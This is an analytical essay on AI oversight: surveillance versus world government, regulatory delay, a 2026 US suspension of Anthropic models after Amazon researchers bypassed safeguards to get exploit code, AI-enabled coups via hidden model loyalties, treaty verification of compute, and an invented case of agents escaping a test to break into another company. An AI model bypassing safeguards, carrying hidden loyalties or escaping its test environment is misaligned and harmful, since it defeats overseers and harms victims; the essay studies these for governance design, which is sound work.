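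That leaves extremely effective policing and a global authority that can overrule states. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert officials, who could send the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of its output. He also argues that governments might have to build such a system before they knew they needed it, because a recipe for mass destruction could spread within days.

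He acknowledges that a surveillance system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not reach an overall verdict on whether the world should create these powers.

### Caplan's fear of a world government

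The economist Bryan Caplan had already made the opposing case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. The worst regimes of the 20th century did not last long in their most brutal form. Caplan notes in a 2005 Econlib post that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began to open its economy after Mao.

Caplan thinks later leaders lost faith partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours to be compared with and no foreign enemies to fear, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. New technology might also help a regime survive changes of leader. Caplan suggests on Econlib that the regime could use genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party.

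Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years (Econlib, 2008). In his chapter, he put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if only one country remains.

The disagreement with Bostrom depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance of a devastating technology, r the share of that danger that a world government would remove and narrower measures would not, t the extra chance of lasting tyranny, and w how bad such a tyranny would be compared with the devastation. A world government is worth the risk if p × r is greater than t × w.

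Suppose tyranny and devastation are equally bad, so w is 1, and t is Caplan's 25%. If p is 20% and r is 50%, a world government has a 10% chance of preventing devastation and isn't worth the risk. If p is 60% and r is 70%, that chance rises to 42% and a world government is worth the risk. If t is only 5%, it's worth the risk even in the first case.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and Caplan calls his figures guesswork. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, thinks a world government would have "far less than" a 50% chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two, but still considers the risk grave. The value of w also depends on which disaster we mean. Humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people, perhaps sooner than from a thousand years of tyranny, but not from extinction.

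Critics can also dispute r. One argument in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay replying to Bostrom, is that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered plague without mass surveillance. Bostrom suggests ways to reduce t, such as requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone could search the recordings. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

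### Harms that nobody sees

A strong overseer can also do a lot of damage without bad intentions. If a regulator approves a dangerous product, the victims can be identified and their families can complain, but if it blocks a good one, the people who would have benefited usually never find out.

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving drugs, but that he could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. The agency's most celebrated decision was its reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal in the early 1960s to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere.

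Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Sam Peltzman, whose theory of regulation appeared in the section on capture, found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half. He concluded that patients had lost more from going without new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Other economists have questioned how much of the fall the law caused.

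A later reform gives a better idea of how much harm delay does. From 1992 the agency charged companies fees, hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But hurrying reviewers can also do harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

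The same regulator can be too strict about some drugs and too lenient about others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a trial that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of withholding a good one. They calculated that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few treatments, was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the FDA's threshold.

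Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution. Suppose a product brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 2% chance of a hidden defect that a year of tests would reveal. If the defect would do 100 of damage before a recall, the expected loss is 2, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting a year. If the damage were permanent and totalled 5,000, the expected loss would be 100, and the delay would be worthwhile. However, waiting can also do permanent harm, since patients die while drugs that could have saved them are under review.

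AI regulators may also be blamed for different decisions than drug regulators are. Millions of people notice within minutes when a government switches off a model they use, whereas the worst accidents have not happened yet. An AI regulator might therefore be too lenient with new models, unless a recent incident has frightened the public.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was reserved for trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut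 off everyone.

The government acted on a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, and in one case Fable wrote code that exploited a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known.

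Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including some much weaker ones. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran the test itself, and the government did not publish its evidence.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. Commerce had used them before to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

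The legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers someone who types a question and gets an answer, because that person never receives the model. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

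Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the June order. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies. This doesn't prove that the security concern was insincere, but an official who wanted to punish a company could have issued the same letter.

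Allies lost access without a say. The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned against depending on a few models the way the world once depended on a few linked banks. India proposed a $5 billion fund to develop its own AI, and a British company sought partners for a British model.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to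 powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research.

The order did get a safeguard improved within weeks, whereas the European Commission was still asking AI companies questions four months after it gained enforcement powers. But the government also gained influence over a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk another shutdown. Controls on foreign customers also would not have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, because those happened during its own tests.

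### How a small group could seize power

The June order still needed officials to write it and a company to obey it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make most of this human cooperation unnecessary.

People who try to seize power have always needed many others to go along with them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and within about three hours legislators had voted against the decree.

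Suppose a coup needs 200 officers, each is 98% likely to obey, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The coup then succeeds less than 2% of the time. If machines do most of the work and only five officers have to obey, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real coups can survive some refusals, but needing fewer accomplices would still help the plotters.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

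- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader instead of the law.
- Someone at a developer gives its models a hidden loyalty, and the army or government later adopts them.
- A few people keep sole access to systems that are better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters. A single government project would be especially attractive to plotters. It could end the race between a country's developers and stop dangerous work with one order, but it would also give very few people control of the strongest systems.

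The argument holds only if AI can replace people in most of these roles and rivals have nothing comparable. Several developers now have models of roughly similar ability, which makes it harder for any one group to gain sole access. The worry about hidden loyalties is less speculative. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which deceptive behaviour that researchers planted in some models survived standard safety training.

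### What checks cost in speed

Requiring a second body's consent makes abuse harder, but it also blocks more justified orders. Suppose each of two bodies would approve 20% of abusive orders and 90% of justified ones, and they judge independently. Requiring both to approve cuts the share of abusive orders that go through from 20% to 4%, but raises the share of justified orders that are blocked from 10% to 19%. Getting consent also takes time, and the two bodies can deadlock.

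Courts that review a decision afterwards usually don't delay it much, but the review itself can be slow. South Korea's parliament rejected martial law within hours, but the Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon. A user of Fable, a legal technology company, sued over the June order on day 11, and the order was gone a week later. American export law also exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review. Intelligence surveillance offers a faster model. In an emergency, American officials can begin wiretapping at once, but they must apply to a special court within seven days.

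A time limit doesn't delay the first decision, but an order can lapse while the threat continues, as happened to the UN's North Korea panel when Russia vetoed its renewal. Renewal can also become automatic. American presidents have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

Overseers can explain a decision quickly, but the explanation can reveal secrets, such as how to get past a model's safeguards. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for its evidence, its legal basis and the conditions for lifting the June order. They offered to hear secret details in a classified meeting. Mehta suggests borrowing a method from banking. Regulators publish a warning indicator and must explain their decisions by reference to it, but they keep the final say. This lets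 them act quickly and lets outsiders see when they treat one company differently from another.

Rival centres of authority give people an alternative when one treats them badly. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving abroad. In June, customers who lost Fable could still switch to other models. Some policy specialists in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* want countries such as Canada to form an authority independent of the United States and China. But one of them admitted that if Carney called for a pause in AI development today, "nothing would happen".

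Rivals delay urgent decisions more than any other check on an overseer's power, because a dangerous model has to be stopped everywhere. If five governments each had a developer that could build the model, four could halt work overnight but would still have to persuade the fifth.

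## Proposed international bodies for advanced AI

Governments spent much of 2026 proposing international bodies for advanced AI. Most of the proposals borrow from four existing organisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits states against them, and the IAEA sends inspectors. The table shows how much of an overseer's work each one does. It omits membership because all four let states choose whether to join.

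| Task | IPCC | FSB | ICAO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Reviews published research | Asks national regulators | Audits national regulators | Sends its own inspectors |
| Judging | Summarises what scientists know | Identifies risks and weak rules | Reports where a state falls short | Reports whether it can account for nuclear material |
| Deciding | Left to states | Makes recommendations that states can ignore | Sets standards, but states can opt out | Its board can find a breach, but states choose the response |
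| Sanctioning | Left to states | Left to states | Left to states, which can ban each other's airlines | Left to states, mainly through the UN Security Council |
| Revising | New assessment every five to seven years | Updates its recommendations | Amends its standards | New inspection powers need each state's consent |

An IPCC for AI is the easiest of the proposed bodies to set up because governments would give up almost nothing, and the UN already has one. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the loss of human control in September, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But much of the best evidence about AI is in company records that the panel has no right to see, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

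The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members agree on recommendations, and each government decides whether to write them into law. This works fairly well for banks because national regulators already have the power to inspect them. Few countries have regulators with that power over AI developers, so a similar body for AI would at first have little to coordinate.

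The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states' aviation authorities rather than inspecting airlines itself. Other states supply the pressure to improve, since the United States and the EU can keep out airlines from badly supervised countries. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar body for AI that would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell those countries the materials for advanced AI. The proposal is weak because refusing American models would hurt most customers more than it would hurt the United States, the country most worth certifying.

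Only the IAEA model lets an international body carry out its own inspections, but others must still act on the findings, as the long dispute over Iran shows.

### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Led by | Backers | Notable absentees | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Finland and Norway | 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | United States, China, Britain, France | Non-binding appeal |
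| Technology stability board | Canada | Under discussion with allies | No membership yet | Not launched |
| Paris declaration | France | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Non-binding promises |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 38 founding members | United States | Treaty signed, not yet fully operating |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory tests before release and enough access for outside evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that would combine ICAO's work with the IAEA's. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global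 oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the capability thresholds at which the institution would convene them.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) for seven years and wants something similar for AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the proposed board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That goes well beyond the role of the FSB, which leaves national regulators to examine individual banks. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that Canada wanted to set up the board "very quickly", but he did not directly answer when asked whether it was certain to happen, Global News (2026) reports. The FSB's current chair, Andrew Bailey, told Politico that he would press for more international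 testing of advanced models.

Carney also raised the matter with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that Carney wanted countries at least to develop ways of monitoring AI and share what they learn from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account of their meeting mentions no mechanism or timetable.

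The French-led declaration of 9 November is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France and Japan among the governments, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies, so the list may still have been changing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

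The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise is valuable because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test. Their promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so the terms OpenAI already gives its evaluators would presumably qualify. The declaration also sets no common limit on acceptable risk. The signatories did not commit to a new institution and agreed only to explore whether some "cooperation mechanism" would help.

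China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the four based on a treaty. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and nine more have joined them since. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first member to approve the agreement. The Russian government's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru.

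Magliveras (2026) explains that WAICO will have a decision-making council and a secretariat. WAICO's priority is to help poorer countries develop and use AI. Many governments want that help, but WAICO's stated aims are about cooperation, not inspecting developers. Kazakhstan has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control, so countries apparently don't have to choose between them yet.

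Britain has since proposed a fifth route. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. It would cover human control, incident reporting, independent assessment and public benefit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait that long to act. If models' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow roughly eightfold before the summit.

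### What inspectors would have to check

The Call for Control asks for an institution that can "enable verification" but doesn't explain how. Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without outside tests. Inspectors would probably start with the chips, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to its buyer.

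Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took roughly 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true figure could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Even 5,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which were among the leading chips of that period, could repeat the training of GPT-4 in just under four months. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, and that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, as the research group Epoch AI estimates.

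A registered chip could show roughly where it is by answering a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software for its chips. Such checks may be enough to catch ordinary smugglers, but a government might extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from another device.

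Large data centres are difficult to hide. A hundred thousand H100 chips need about 150 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment as well as the power lines. But the images can't show what the chips are computing, so a data centre that trains a banned model may look just like one that serves customers.

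Inspectors could check a declared training run by rerunning parts of it. In a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change. Inspectors pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training on chips they trust, and see whether they arrive at the next copy. They also compare the computing used in all the declared runs with what the developer's chips could have done in that time, because a large gap may mean the developer is hiding a run.

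Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a random sample of chips. If a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a banned run, inspectors who examine the activity of 600 random chips have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5,000. But they can't find those 5,000 this way if the country never registered them, so the method depends on a complete original count.

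*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The report concludes that states could eventually verify compliance without exposing their secrets, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools.

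| Step | What exists | What needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Factory and sales records | Ways to find chips sold before the count began |
| Locating chips | Location software | Chips that a determined government can't tamper with |
| Monitoring data centres | Satellite images, electricity records, site visits | Devices that record activity without revealing secrets |
| Checking training runs | Methods that work in small experiments | Reliable checks on the largest runs |

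The last row is probably the hardest. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors have to tell harmless differences from cheating. Developers also now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks. During this training, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers customers, which makes the training easier to disguise.

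### A draft treaty

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries with these main obligations:

- Nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them.
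- Anyone with computing power greater than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to register the chips and keep them where inspectors could monitor them.
- Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The limits on training and on chips complement each other. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape registration is too slow to be much of a threat by itself. However, 100 such groups could reach the limit in 18 days if connecting them over the internet caused no delay. In practice the connections would slow them down, but inspectors would still have to look for small groups working together.

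The draft would let people keep using existing models, but it is still extremely deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because it would stop the leading developers from doing what they most want to do. The ban on research looks harder to enforce than the limit on training. Scientists can develop new ideas without the large power supply that training needs, so detecting banned research could mean monitoring what thousands of them read, write and discuss, with many of the dangers of Bostrom's surveillance system. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

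A less ambitious agreement would need much less inspection. For example, governments that promised only to report serious incidents would not have to open their data centres to each other, but they would have to trust each other's reports.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

The comparison with nuclear weapons is most useful for inspection. Both technologies depend on a scarce material or component that inspectors can count, and the largest facilities are hard to conceal. In both cases, inspectors compare a country's declarations with what they find, and the greatest danger is an undeclared site.

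But the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites that they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to start with two of those powers, the United States and China, because they have the most capable models.

Private companies build most frontier models, and their secrets are worth a great deal to competitors. A government that signed an AI agreement would need the power to make its companies admit foreign inspectors. The Paris declaration partly avoids this problem by having companies sign for themselves, but Google and Meta could decline to sign.

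Inspectors can also measure how dangerous uranium is. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and bombs typically need about 90%. The computing used to train an AI model is a much rougher guide to how dangerous the model is, and it becomes less reliable every year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched with 10^24 about 27 months from now. A bomb still needs about as much uranium as it did in 1970, but governments would have to keep lowering the limit on computing.

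The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models may be that models can be copied. Inspectors may notice stolen uranium because the store has less of it, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The thief can run the copy on a tiny fraction of the chips used to train the model. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had stopped training a dangerous model, but they could hardly prove that nobody had kept a copy. An AI agreement therefore has to work before training ends, while nuclear inspectors can sometimes find missing material years later.

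That leaves little time for diplomacy. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Broad inspections became compulsory for most countries only under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

### Starting without Washington and Beijing

In his essay on the early death of international AI governance, Leicht argues that an agreement without the United States would be a farce, because most frontier models are American. He thinks a Chinese-led body would do little better, because Washington would be suspicious of any country that joined, and few governments want to risk their access to American chips. The leading countries may see proposals from middle powers such as Canada or Britain as an attempt to catch up by slowing everyone else down.

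Leicht also warns that governments may change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as fairly technical consumer regulation. When AI became politically important, senior politicians took over and reopened compromises that officials had made. Compromises in an international treaty could be reopened in the same way several times. He would rather prepare narrow proposals that leaders can adopt in a crisis, and offers the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a model, although that deal didn't last.

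Leicht's view that middle powers cared less about AI than the great powers and knew less about it now looks dated, because by the autumn of 2026 middle-power leaders were proposing most of the new institutions. His point about leverage still looks right. The Netherlands perhaps has the most leverage of the middle powers, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, which has given the US government a say in where ASML sells them.

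Middle powers can still restrict what happens in their own countries. They could recognise each other's tests, refuse models that fail them and warn each other about incidents. These measures would not stop a training run in California or Hangzhou, but a developer might accept one joint test more readily than a dozen national ones.

Countries have started treaties without the great powers before. Canada led the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty because they felt vulnerable to a neighbour that had never accepted it. Members of an AI agreement that required real restraint could face similar pressure to leave.

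Nuclear test monitoring is a more promising precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, governments set up a group of scientists in Geneva to work out how countries could share seismic readings and detect underground explosions. The group worked for two decades and began large international trials in 1984, so a method was ready when governments negotiated a test ban in the 1990s. The treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. American and Soviet scientists took part in the Geneva group, so middle powers did not do this alone. Still, the precedent suggests that technical work can begin long before the most powerful governments agree to be bound by the results.

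Some of that work has begun for AI. The Paris declaration backs an existing international network that is trying to make countries' evaluation methods comparable, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to propose international technical standards. If an accident changed the American or Chinese government's mind, negotiators could at least work from methods that had already been tested, just as negotiators after Chernobyl had draft guidelines on nuclear accidents to work from.

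## Designing an AI overseer to withstand these failures

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* For each of an overseer's tasks, the table lists a typical failure and a remedy. Experiments are the strongest evidence for a remedy, followed by comparisons of real cases and then by argument alone.

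| Task | Typical failure | Countermeasure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | The country with the leading developers stays out | Trade or other benefits that only members get | Comparison of cases, chiefly the Montreal Protocol | Members lose business with outsiders and risk retaliation |
| Finding out | The developer hires a lenient auditor | Auditors assigned at random and paid from a common fund | Experiment, but on Indian factories | Qualified auditors are scarce and need time to learn each company's systems |
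| Judging | Officials fear for their budget if they upset the industry or its political allies | Funding by a levy on developers, fixed by law for several years | Comparison of cases, with mixed results | Developers may expect favours in return |
| Deciding | Officials keep waiting for more evidence | Pre-agreed triggers for action | Comparison of cases, with mixed results | False alarms |
| Deciding | One member blocks action | Decisions that stand unless a majority objects | Comparison of cases, with mixed results | Decisions can take effect with little active support |
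| Sanctioning | The only penalty is too small to hurt or too drastic to use | Graduated sanctions | Comparison of cases, mostly small communities | A rich developer can treat the first penalties as a fee |
| Revising | Rules outlive the technology they were written for | Fixed dates for review | Argument, plus one favourable case | Lobbyists get a new chance at every review |

Only the audit reform has been tested in an experiment, in Gujarat. The evidence on decisions that stand unless a majority objects comes mainly from the EU's deficit fines. The World Trade Organization goes further, since its rulings stand unless every member agrees to reject them. Both rules removed one obstacle to action but exposed another. The evidence in favour of review dates comes from the Montreal Protocol, whose members must reassess its controls at least every four years. They tightened the controls repeatedly,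 though they might have done so without a schedule.

A levy could pay for a much larger staff than AI regulators have now. If developers with a combined revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it, the overseer would have $100 million a year, enough for 400 specialists at $250,000 each. Fees from drug companies paid for more reviewers at the American drug regulator, but Congress renews the fees every five years after the agency has negotiated with the companies, which gives them a regular say in how the agency works. An AI levy would be safer if the law set the rate and developers had no part in deciding how to spend the money.

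The case for graduated sanctions comes largely from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities managed themselves, some for centuries. Where these arrangements lasted, a first offender usually paid very little, and penalties rose with repeated or serious offences. A small penalty shows everyone that someone is watching, and people are willing to impose it. Suppose a board would impose a $20 million fine in 90% of proven cases, but a shutdown costing $500 million in only 2%. The fine would then cost an offender $18 million on average, and the shutdown $10 million. But Ostrom's farmers and fishers expected to live beside each other for decades. A developer that expects one breakthrough to win the race might reach it before the penalties became serious, so an overseer needs the power to go straight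 to severe penalties.

### An invented incident

In this invented case, a developer called Calder is training a model and expects to finish in 75 days. At 2 a.m. on day 1, during a security test, some of its agents get out of the test environment through a badly configured server and break into another company's systems. Calder's monitoring raises an alert at 2 p.m., and engineers stop the test an hour later, but the training continues.

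Five countries, including Calder's own, have given an overseer authority over developers in their territory, and each country has one seat on the overseer's board. The example starts after Calder's government has agreed to join, though persuading it would probably have been the hardest step.

| | Weak design | Strengthened design |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer reports once it has confirmed a serious incident | The developer reports within 24 hours of the first alert; cloud providers and victims report too |
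| Evidence | Written questions and a report by the developer's own auditor | Full logs, interviews and two audit teams drawn at random |
| Pausing training | The board decides unanimously | A duty officer must pause the affected training if agents reach an outside system; customers keep their existing models |
| Resuming training | The developer decides, unless the board has ordered a pause | The director proposes terms, which stand unless three of the five members object within three days |
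| Penalties | Loss of the developer's licence | Rising fines, then longer pauses, then loss of the licence |
| Limits on the overseer | Ordinary courts | A court rules on any challenge within ten days; a pause ends after 60 days unless a majority renews it |

Under the weak design, Calder takes 12 days to work out that its agents were responsible and reports the incident on day 15. The overseer sends questions on day 20. On day 41 it receives a summary in which Calder's auditor blames the server and confirms that engineers have repaired it. The overseer's staff are unconvinced and recommend a pause. When the board meets on day 60, four members agree, but Calder's government wants more evidence, so the board postpones the decision to day 90. Nobody proposes taking away Calder's licence, because hospitals and banks in all five countries use its models. Calder finishes training on day 75 without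 having paused, so the board never decides whether training may resume.

Under the strengthened design, a cloud provider reports strange traffic to the overseer at 8 p.m. on day 1. The duty officer phones Calder, which confirms that the traffic came from its test. She orders the pause at 10 p.m., 20 hours after the agents got out. The next day the overseer draws its two audit teams. One works from Calder's logs and the other from the cloud provider's and the victim's.

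On day 9 the first team blames the server and confirms that it has been repaired. The second team finds that agents escaped by the same route in two earlier tests without Calder noticing. The director concludes that Calder's monitoring is a bigger problem than its server. On day 10 he proposes that training may resume once Calder has improved its monitoring and outsiders have repeated the test without an escape. Calder's government objects that these terms are too strict, and another government objects because it wants a longer pause. Two objections are not enough to block the terms, so they take effect on day 13.

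In the repeat test on day 18, the agents find another way out. Calder closes it, passes on day 26 and resumes training on day 27. It pays a modest fine for missing the earlier escapes. If it had hidden them, the overseer would have started with a much heavier penalty.

If each day of delay costs Calder $5 million, the 26-day pause costs $130 million. The automatic rule will also stop harmless work. If there are nine false alarms for every real incident, and each false alarm takes two days to clear up, developers lose another $90 million at the same daily cost. The strengthened design is worth having only if the harm it prevents per real incident exceeds $220 million plus its running costs.

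The good outcome also depends on the cloud provider. Without its report, the pause would have had to wait until Calder reported the alert, which it could have done as late as 2 p.m. on day 2. If nobody had noticed the traffic, the strengthened overseer would have done no better than the weak one.

### Two overseers instead of one

An overseer that performs each of its six tasks successfully 90% of the time succeeds overall about 53% of the time. Suppose a country adds a second overseer that is just as good. If their failures are independent, both fail about 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so at least one succeeds 78% of the time. But if whatever defeats one always defeats the other, the chance of success stays at 53% despite the expense of the second overseer.

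Real pairs would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared problem defeats both overseers a quarter of the time, and they otherwise fail independently, with each succeeding 53% of the time overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 69%, and adding more overseers with the same weakness could not raise it above 75%.

Overseers share failures when they rely on the same data, funders or staff:

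- If both work from the developer's logs, neither will find what the logs leave out. Calder's earlier escapes came to light because the second team had other records.
- If one legislature pays for both, it can cut both budgets in the same year. If developers pay for both, each has the same reason to be lenient.
- If both recruit from the same few companies, their staff may share the same assumptions about what is safe.

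Shared methods are also a risk. METR now examines both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about both.

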